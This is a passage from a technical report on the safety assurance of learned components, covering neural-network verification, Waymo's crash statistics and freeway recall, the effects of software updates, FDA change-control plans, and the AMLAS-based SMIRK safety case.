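| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle when it was in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither guarded car completed its route, because each trial ended when the car stopped. A separate test of replanning used another simulator and a planner that could use the guard's warnings, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

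Ten runs without a collision would by themselves be consistent with a collision rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that the sensors work and that all obstacles are stationary. The proof also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, as Bansal and colleagues note, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

The use of lane detection is also open to question. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards forbid a safety layer to rely on unverifiable learned outputs. They argue that lane detection can be an exception because it is independent of obstacle detection, and because a car that misjudges its lane is unsafe anyway. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the car act unsafely, *f*₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the guard.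 If both faults occur together, the probability of an unsafe action is:

| System | Probability | With *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.56 |

Bansal and colleagues call the increase over Perception Simplex marginal, but with these invented values the risk almost triples. How much that matters depends on how often the two faults coincide. Their definition of independence requires only that neither function feeds into the other. In TransFuser++, both outputs come from one network and the same sensors, so glare could disturb both at once. The guard might then detect a person with its lidar but ignore them because the network has put them in the wrong lane.

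### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification applies to the learned component itself. A program tries to prove that the network meets a partial specification, which requires the output to satisfy a postcondition for every input that satisfies a precondition.

The four-neuron braking network from earlier, which passed its tests with full coverage but failed at 5 m, makes a convenient example. The property is that *y* is greater than zero, so that the car brakes, at every distance *d* from 0 to 19 m. Each neuron follows one straight line until it switches on or off, so the verifier can divide the range at the switching points and check each piece exactly:

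| Distance | Output *y* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 m | 20 − *d* | At least 16, so the property holds |
| 4 to 5 m | 100 − 21*d* | Falls from 16 to −5, so it fails |
| 5 to 6 m | 19*d* − 100 | Rises from −5 to 14, so it fails |
| 6 to 19 m | 20 − *d* | At least 1, so it holds |

The verifier finds the gap that the coverage measures missed, and gives *d* = 5 as a counterexample.

A large network has too many pieces to check individually, so verifiers calculate bounds on the output. If these bounds are too loose, they may not prove anything useful. For distances from 6 to 10 m, a verifier that considers each neuron separately can conclude only that *y* is at least −150, although the true minimum is 10. The leading tools get tighter bounds by tracking how the neurons' outputs vary together, and they split the problem into smaller parts where the bounds are still too loose. If a tool runs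 out of time before it finishes, it produces neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### ACAS Xu and larger networks

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its 45 experimental networks have 300 neurons each and take five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Each network outputs one of five pieces of advice, such as a turn or "clear of conflict". Because the inputs are few and are all physical quantities, engineers can write meaningful requirements. For instance, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

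In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties, which make 186 combinations of property and network. Checking one combination took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. By 2026, three tools could settle all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per combination, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The tools proved that the property held in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47.

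The competition also included much larger networks. These are results for α,β-CROWN, the winning tool:

| Network | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, about 13,000 parameters | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
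| Traffic sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every property of a network with 138 million parameters, but only 62% of the properties for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, which contain more complicated operations. Bansal and colleagues argue that verification does not scale to the networks in modern vehicles. This is still a reasonable view of whole driving systems, but it no longer holds for every large network.

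Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In one set of small-image classifiers from the competition, a network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, it was correct and the verifier could prove that no such change would alter the answer. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

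A safety case that uses a proof must also justify trust in the verifier. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN gave one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. That may be a real advance, but ACT gave ten bad results elsewhere, and mistaken proofs would be hard to notice in the transformer test because its designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples. The runner-up, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created in two months with an AI coding assistant, had no bad results. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that others can check. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, much as the simplex architecture lets them trust only the guard. Rounding is a further complication because many verifiers assume exact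 arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers.

### Choosing the property

Most of the competition's image properties concern local robustness. The precondition allows small changes to one particular photograph, and the postcondition requires the network's answer to stay the same. In one benchmark, the change is a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for one photograph of a pedestrian does not cover other pedestrians, or the same pedestrian in fog, which changes the pixels far more than the precondition allows.

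A proof also can't show that the engineers chose the right property. When a verifier refutes a property of an ACAS Xu network, the network may be dangerous or the requirement may be too strict, and someone who understands collision avoidance has to decide which. Even if every property held, the aircraft might still collide, because a collision also depends on how the pilots respond and how the other aircraft moves.

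Some benchmarks come closer to safety requirements. One, covering nine control tasks with two to six variables, tests whether a network correctly marks out a set of safe states that the system never leaves, which is the condition a simplex guard needs. The proof has to cover the whole range of states rather than small regions around a few examples. The best tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. However, the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and receive the system's state directly instead of inferring it from images.

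For images, researchers have tried attaching a second network that generates pictures from a few numbers. One benchmark does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that vary the scenery, so the property can cover every combination within a range. Nine tools settled all 60 of the benchmark's properties. These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, and the team still has to show that those include the images a real camera would capture on the taxiway.

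## Evidence from operation and the effect of updates

Cars in service meet fog, roadworks and pedestrians as often as these actually occur on the road, so their record avoids many of the doubts about whether a test set or simulator is realistic. But serious accidents are so rare that it takes a long time to learn much about them from the record, and manufacturers keep changing the software in the meantime.

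### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as people. In 2013, US traffic killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as one test and used the formula for tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, this gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

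A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. This is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Supporting the same claim would require about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer, unless the difference is large. Kalra and Paddock calculated these distances for three kinds of harm, all at 95% confidence:

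| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

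"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles. Google's project later became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles is nearly the 275 million in the table, but it doesn't establish the claim about deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an unoccupied Waymo, and a person in one of the other vehicles died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but human death rates include crashes of that kind. With no deaths, 271.3 million miles would support an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. One death raises the bound to 1.75, and two raise it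 to 2.32. The human rate is also a national average that includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes.

The shortfall isn't evidence that the cars are dangerous. Even a fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The mileage is more than enough, however, to assess injury rates.

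### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo takes its crashes from the reports that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires from operators. It takes the human figures from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. These are the results for all its cities together:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
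|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo makes three corrections to the human benchmark. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it raises the human injury rate to allow for them. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. Finally, it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a crash on US roads involves 1.8 vehicles on average and the human mileage total includes the miles driven by all of them. If each crash were counted only once, the human rate would be little more than half the comparable figure, and a driverless fleet that crashed as often as people would look almost twice as bad.

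The first correction matters less than one might expect. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals from the number of crashes, and they are much wider for rare outcomes. Its percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected from the benchmark. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 85%. The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on only three crashes, compared with an expected 58, so its interval runs from about 85% to 99%. These intervals cover only chance variation in the crash counts, not errors in the corrections or differences in driving conditions that the data can't separate. For example, Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

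The size of the reduction also depends heavily on the human drivers in each city. Waymo's injury rate was 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49, so the reductions were 90% and 65%. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is right for estimating how Waymo changes the number of crashes in a city. But a passenger who would otherwise have ridden with a sober, attentive driver may gain less.

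### Independent analyses

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem by reading the descriptions of driverless crashes and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They did this instead of raising the human figures. They began with 1,692 records from several companies, which described 977 separate incidents. Removing events such as a car scraping its underside on a car park entrance left 736 crashes, of which they judged 22% reportable or possibly reportable.

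Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction for injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. By city, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% above the human one in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure is far below Waymo's 90%, probably in part because Teoh and colleagues included crashes without injuries and used the human average for the whole urban area.

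Insurance claims are a third measure. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reduction was still 90% compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo's newer vehicles therefore explain little of the difference.

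The types of crash are also consistent with these findings. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, but 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage and finds the same pattern for intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

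These analyses are not fully independent, because they rely on Waymo for crash reports, mileage or both. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for its competitors. Even so, three different methods of measuring crashes give large reductions, and it is hard to think of an error that would produce an 80% reduction in all of them. Field data now provide good evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than average human driving on city streets in its service areas. The evidence applies to the whole service, including the remote staff who help cars in unusual situations.

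### Hazards that the averages missed

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

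Waymo already knew about the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the history:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp closure signs and enters a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 20 April | A company safety committee begins to review the six events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the service responds to closures |
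| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 driving systems |
| 16 to 29 June | All affected cars receive new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |

The software had failed to recognise some construction zones and had sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard over staying out of them. The update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Less than five months later, the same kind of event led to California's restriction. Earlier recalls had followed a collision with a utility pole in 2024 and cars passing stopped school buses in 2025.

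The crash statistics could not have revealed this, because they cover only surface streets and the recall report doesn't mention a collision in any of the 13 events. Even if Waymo had included freeways, 13 events without an injury would have left the average unchanged.

The events also show how a fleet differs from a population of human drivers. When one driver misreads a closure, the next may read it correctly. All of Waymo's affected cars had the same fault, so five of them failed in the same city on one day and seven in another. A fleet can therefore have an excellent average safety record over millions of miles even if a rare set of conditions endangers many cars at once. Shared software also makes faults faster to correct, since Waymo could update all 3,871 systems in two weeks and nobody could retrain that many drivers so quickly.

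### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the standard that requires an assurance case for autonomous products, also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). Philip Koopman, who has done much to develop the idea, describes an SPI as a measurement with a threshold that is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least in doubt, and the developers have to find out why. SPIs make use of events such as a car entering a closed lane, which shows that something in the safety argument is wrong whether or not the car hits anyone.

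Suppose a safety case depends on the assumption that a car wrongly enters no more than one freeway work zone in 10,000. The indicator is the number of wrong entries divided by the number of work zones encountered. If the assumption holds, the expected number of wrong entries after 5,000 encounters is at most 0.5, and the chance of three or more is at most about 1.4%. Three entries are therefore strong evidence against the assumption. If one entry in a hundred leads to an injury, the expected number of injuries from those three is only 0.03, so a team that waited for injuries would probably have to wait for about a hundred entries.

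The 1.4% figure is correct only if the entries are independent. Five cars that fail on one day may share a single cause, so a team should examine the causes as well as the count. If a fault can affect the whole fleet, it may be wise to investigate the first entry instead of waiting for a third.

A general performance measure, such as a detector's average precision, becomes an SPI only if a claim in the safety case depends on it. An SPI can also concern the car's surroundings or the operator's procedures, such as the share of planned closures that reach the car's map before work begins. CUBICS, the method for estimating failure rates by situation, is structured similarly. Herd and colleagues give each component a "safety contract", whose assumptions describe how often each situation occurs and whose guarantees describe how well the component performs in each. Data from operation update both.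 In the earlier pedestrian detector example, an increase in rainy nights from 1% to 5% of encounters quadrupled the overall failure rate. With such a contract, the team could detect the change in weather before it had counted enough missed pedestrians to detect the higher failure rate. Herd and colleagues have not yet connected the contracts of several components, such as perception and planning.

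The freeway events illustrate a problem with relying on a car's own records for SPIs. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone can't record that it has entered one, so the operator needs another source of information, such as the road authority's schedule of closures or people who review recordings. SPIs are also limited to claims the developers thought of. If nobody wrote down an assumption about police holding back traffic, no indicator will test it until an incident brings it to the team's attention.

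### What an update does to earlier evidence

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by multiple versions of its software. Waymo pools all releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes in each group for firm conclusions. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's safety record so far, but less useful for deciding whether the next release is safe.

The difference is easy to calculate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the cars averaged about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If Waymo replaced its software every month (an invented interval), the human rates would predict these numbers:

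| Harm expected at human rates | One month of driving | All 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 63 | 1,024 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 3.5 | 58 |
| Deaths, at the national rate | 0.2 | 3 |

At its usual rate, Waymo would have about 11 injury crashes in a month. A software release that doubled the rate would probably be noticed, but one that raised it by half would have only about a 40% chance of producing a statistically significant increase. A month of driving provides practically no information about the rate of deaths. By the time there was enough data to detect a moderate deterioration, another release would have replaced the one that caused it.

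Assessors therefore have to rely on evidence from earlier versions, and they need a reason to believe it still applies. Zhao and colleagues, whose Bayesian method also applies here, found that an assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse still has some testing to do. A simpler calculation shows how doubt accumulates over successive updates. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the current version meets its target and 90% sure that each update preserves this. Without new evidence, the assessor can be only 56% sure after five updates. If good checks raise confidence in each update to 99%, the assessor can still be about 90% sure after five.

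Freezing the software after certification avoids this loss, because all later experience is with the same version. Aviation largely works this way, and anyone changing certified software first analyzes the effects. But a frozen version keeps its known faults, and the conditions it operates in change. If Waymo had kept its April software, its cars would have continued driving into construction zones unless the company had stopped using freeways.

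An update can reduce the expected harm and still weaken the safety case. Suppose an update removes a known fault that causes 30% of all failures, but has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that adds as many failures as the old version had in total. The expected failure rate falls to 0.70 + 0.05 × 1, or 75% of the old one. But there is also a 5% chance that failures rise by 70%, so without further evidence the update can't meet a safety case that requires 99% confidence in no deterioration. Never updating is unsatisfactory, and so is updating whenever the average improves, so the manufacturer needs ways to reduce the chance of introducing a new fault.

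Ullrich and colleagues describe how modular design with fixed interfaces allows engineers to replace one module without assuring the whole car again, provided that the new module meets its specification. This can work well for a braking rule. But a pedestrian detector has only a partial specification, so a new one can satisfy every written requirement and still miss people the old one detected.

Waymo has a different argument for carrying confidence from one release to the next. It uses a fixed set of methods and acceptance criteria to decide whether each release is ready, and uses its on-road record to check that process. A good record then increases confidence that the same process will approve good releases in future. Waymo supports this with results from June 2026, when its safety figures had held steady as the service expanded to airports and it had driven enough miles in Atlanta for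 statistically significant results there.

The argument is sound in principle. It uses data to justify trust in a process, which is the kind of evidence that Littlewood and Strigini found missing for conventional software. By their formula, 20 successful releases in a row would give a probability of 21/22, or about 95%, that the next one succeeds. But the releases have to be comparable, and each must be known to have succeeded, which is difficult to establish when each has too few miles of its own. The June recall and the November restriction suggest that the process works less well for new conditions. On freeways, a repair that passed the process did not fully remove the hazard.

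### Regression tests and staged release

Regression testing repeats earlier tests on new software to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. With conventional code, a single new failure usually blocks the release until an engineer fixes it. A retrained detector almost always fails some tests that the previous version passed, even when it is better overall.

Suppose the old detector missed 200 of 100,000 stop signs and the new one misses 180. The new detector finds 80 signs that the old one missed, and misses 60 that the old one found. Because both detectors were tested on the same images, the team can ignore the signs on which they agree and compare 80 with 60. This difference is just large enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the new version is no worse overall. If the detectors had been tested on separate sets of images, the difference between 200 and 180 could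 easily be due to chance.

The team still has to examine the 60 new failures. They may not matter much if they are scattered among blurred images, but if most of them are signs partly covered by snow, the update has made winter driving more dangerous while improving the average. A sensible release rule therefore limits failures in each important situation as well as in total, and allows no new failures in a small set of critical cases. Once developers have used the failures to improve the detector, they need fresh images to test it, as with any test set.

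Regression tests cover only situations that the team has stored. A staged release limits the harm from situations the tests miss. The new software might first run in shadow mode, then control cars with trained staff on board, then drive 1% of the fleet, and finally all of it. If a safety performance indicator (SPI) crosses its threshold at any stage, the operator restores the old version.

Staging an update works best against frequent or obvious faults. At Waymo's mileage, 1% of the fleet would drive about 170,000 miles in a month and have 0.11 injury crashes on average. An operator would need years to detect a change in that rate. The same cars might produce useful evidence within weeks if the operator tracked work zones or near misses instead. Staging also prevents a shared fault from affecting every car on the first night, which is perhaps its main benefit for a large fleet.

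### Predetermined change control plans

A change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Waiting for a review each time would be impractical for a company that retrains its model several times a year. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

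The FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices with AI divides a plan for changes to a device into three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second, the modification protocol, sets out acceptance criteria and how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination.

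An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, before the law existed. The software helps people with little training take ultrasound images of the heart by assessing the live image and displaying instructions for moving the probe. In one study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists considered 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size of the heart's main pumping chamber. The FDA later singled the device out because its manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan. The rules for this class of device require a protocol that sets the size at which a future change could significantly affect safety, and gives the measures and acceptance criteria for testing smaller changes.

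If such a plan allowed retraining on more images from the same types of patient and probe, the manufacturer would retrain the model, check it on data set aside for testing, and release it if it met the criteria. Extending the software to a different organ would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

The main advantage is that the manufacturer and the regulator agree on the required evidence before anyone has seen the results, so the manufacturer can't lower the threshold when a new model narrowly misses it. The plan also distinguishes routine retraining from retraining that produces a different product.

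Tests of new versions have the same weaknesses as any others. Stored images can show whether a new version of Caption Guidance judges image quality correctly, but in use, the user moves the probe in response to the instructions, which changes the next image. As with a self-driving car, good results on recordings may not carry over to use, so some changes would need new trials with people. Small losses can also add up. If each version may score up to one percentage point below the previous one, ten updates could lower a score of 98.8% to 88.8% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original prevents this. Similarly, when another manufacturer seeks clearance by comparison with an existing device, US law allows only the version from before any changes under the plan to serve as the reference.

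A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, so it suits regular retraining on more of the same kind of data much better than fixes for unexpected failures. If such a fix falls outside the plan, the manufacturer has to submit it for review, and in the meantime patients continue to use the old version or do without the device.

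## Assurance cases that combine process and data evidence

A safety case can combine process and data evidence because it consists of claims, and different claims can be supported by different kinds of evidence. Both kinds are needed because a measured miss rate means little without records of where the test images came from, and even excellent records don't show how often a detector fails. The team starts with a top claim, for instance that a pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements on city streets by day, and breaks it into smaller claims until it can support each one directly with a test result, an analysis or a record.

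### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the York method by Hawkins and colleagues that sets requirements for data, covers the whole development of a learned component in this way. At the end of each of its six stages, the team uses what the stage has produced to fill in a safety argument pattern, which is a ready-made piece of argument with blanks. Together the six completed pieces form the safety case for the component. After a failed test, the team may return to an earlier stage to change the requirements or collect more images.

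AMLAS doesn't sort its documents into process and data evidence, but most of them fall clearly on one side. These are the main items in the 2025 version by Paterson and colleagues:

| Stage | What enters | Process evidence that leaves | Data evidence that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's task | Safety requirements for the component | None |
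| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements and the same descriptions | Requirements in measurable terms; results of expert review | Simulation results, if the team checks the requirements that way |
| 3. Data management | Measurable requirements | Data requirements and their justification; log of how the team made the datasets | The datasets; results of checking them |
| 4. Model learning | Measurable requirements; development and internal test data | Log of design decisions | Internal test results |
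| 5. Verification | The model; verification data; measurable requirements | Justification of the verification data | Test results |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system and its surroundings; specification of the hardware | Log of assumptions; report on the hardware and software; test plan | Results of tests in the complete system |

Stage 4 also produces the model. Formal proofs, which AMLAS allows at stage 5, fit neither column well because they come from mathematical analysis of the finished network.

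The first two stages involve a good deal of judgement, as Paterson and colleagues' example of a stop-sign detector shows. They start from the number of signs a car may acceptably miss in 1,000 miles, allow for how many signs it will meet and how many video frames show each one, and arrive at three requirements. The detector must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. Stage 2 replaces all three with a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector might reach this score while failing one of the original three, so the team has to show that meeting the new requirement also satisfies them. The team also needs evidence that the rest of the car filters out brief false detections, because at 30 frames a second the 1% limit permits one about every three seconds.

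Stage 5 combines the two kinds of evidence most directly. In its pattern, the claim that the model meets a requirement depends on claims that the test results are good enough, the test data are sufficient to check the intent of the requirement, the test platform resembles the real one, and the testers worked independently of the developers.

The team may have to revise the assurance case at stage 6. A car's computer may need a version of the network that stores its weights less precisely, so the team repeats its tests on that hardware. Using the system can also reveal hazards that nobody listed at stage 1. Paterson and colleagues report such a hazard in a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, which could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue.

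### A complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe is the first complete AMLAS case by people other than the method's creators. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. Its radar detects objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then compresses and reconstructs the part of the image that contains the supposed pedestrian. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike the training data, so the system does not brake. This filter is meant to prevent needless emergency braking, which can kill and which the driver has no chance to counteract.

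The team chose very easy conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The case still needed all 34 items that AMLAS prescribed at the time. Its process evidence includes a hazard workshop, formal inspections of the requirements and data documents, and a table that traces each safety requirement to data requirements. Engineers from a company that did not help develop the model led the verification.

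The data evidence comes from images of eight simulated people. Three appeared in the development data, two in the internal tests and three in the verification data, which contained 208,884 images. These are the verification results for four of the six performance requirements:

| Measure | Limit applied | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
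| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also met its requirements for speed and for locating pedestrians, and Borg and colleagues conclude that it satisfies all of them. This conclusion depends on the filter, because the detector alone makes too many false detections. But the fourth requirement, as written, is that 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to contain more, whereas the test allowed 3%. One of the two figures may be a mistake. If the written requirement is the right one, neither version of SMIRK meets all four, because the detector alone fails the third and the filtered version fails the fourth.

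A second problem is that most of the filter's added misses involve one figure. The filter adds 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them are of a male construction worker. By these numbers, the filtered system misses him in more than 8% of the images within 50 m, above the limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of only 0.81% at that distance. The filter probably rejects the worker so often because the three people in the development data wore ordinary clothes. Another SMIRK requirement is that detection must not depend on a pedestrian's appearance. The consequences could be worse than the percentage suggests, because SMIRK never rechecks an object that the filter has rejected, so a single mistake could hide a person for the rest of the encounter.

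For tests of the whole system, the team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK began to brake in all 25 but hit the pedestrian in two, where the pedestrian started no more than 20 m away. In one of these, the car was still travelling at almost its original 16 m/s. Both count as passes because the requirement is to begin braking. SMIRK also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with small random changes. Even if we treat all 50 runs as a random sample, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that SMIRK's rate of failing to brake is below 5.8%.

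Some gaps come from the simulator, where every pedestrian has the same radar signature and nothing appears beside the road unless the team puts it there. The detector therefore meets few objects it could mistake for a person. Another gap would remain on a real road because the 93% threshold comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that it worked for SMIRK in the simulator but did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. The case is good evidence that a team can build and publish a complete argument for others to examine, but it doesn't show that SMIRK would be safe in a car. Borg and colleagues say nobody should ever use it in one.

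Three of the SMIRK safety case's authors also judged some of its evidence themselves, deciding at a meeting that two of the main system tests had passed. People who build a safety case usually want it to succeed, and they tend to read the evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby note that some people consider this confirmation bias an endemic weakness of assurance cases, and that outside reviews typically happen only periodically and late. Nothing in the SMIRK results shows that bias influenced them, but a reader who wanted the case to fail would probably have noticed the construction worker.

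### As safe as practicable, and safe enough

SMIRK's thresholds lack a link to acceptable risk. Kläs and colleagues build that link into the assurance argument, which splits near the top into two branches. In the first, developers argue that they have reduced the risk from faults as far as is reasonably practicable. In the second, they argue with a stated level of confidence that the probability of a dangerous failure is below a numerical target. The target might come from an existing safety standard or from the principle that automated cars should cause fewer crashes than human drivers. Engineers then use a fault tree or similar analysis to work out how much of the permitted risk the learned component may contribute.

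The first branch relies mainly on process evidence. The team might show that it tried several types of network, corrected the label errors it found, and stopped only when further work brought little improvement. None of this counts towards the numerical target, because good training makes a low failure rate more likely but does not measure it. The second branch draws on the specification, statistical tests and operational safeguards such as monitors.

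A team can succeed in either branch and fail in the other. It may have tried every practical improvement and still have a detector that misses one stop sign in 200. If the target is one in 500, the detector isn't safe enough. The reverse can happen when the target is lenient. Kläs and colleagues mention warnings about small risks that people have accepted without a warning until now. Such a warning might be worth having even if it fails 30% of the time. If that is the target, a version that fails 25% of the time meets it. But if a week of correcting labels would reduce the failure rate to 10%, only the first branch requires the team to do that work.

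Both branches have weaknesses. Judging what is "reasonably practicable" requires knowing which measures work and how well. Littlewood and Strigini complained that this knowledge is lacking, and their complaint applies to training methods as much as to code reviews. The numerical branch can look more exact than it is, because a precise result may rest on unexamined assumptions. In the stop-sign calculation, allowing for a few wrong labels more than halved the permitted number of misses. A team that had only promised to label as carefully as practicable would have overlooked this effect. Kläs and colleagues therefore give each input to the calculation its own claim, which an assessor can challenge separately.

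### From causes to failures

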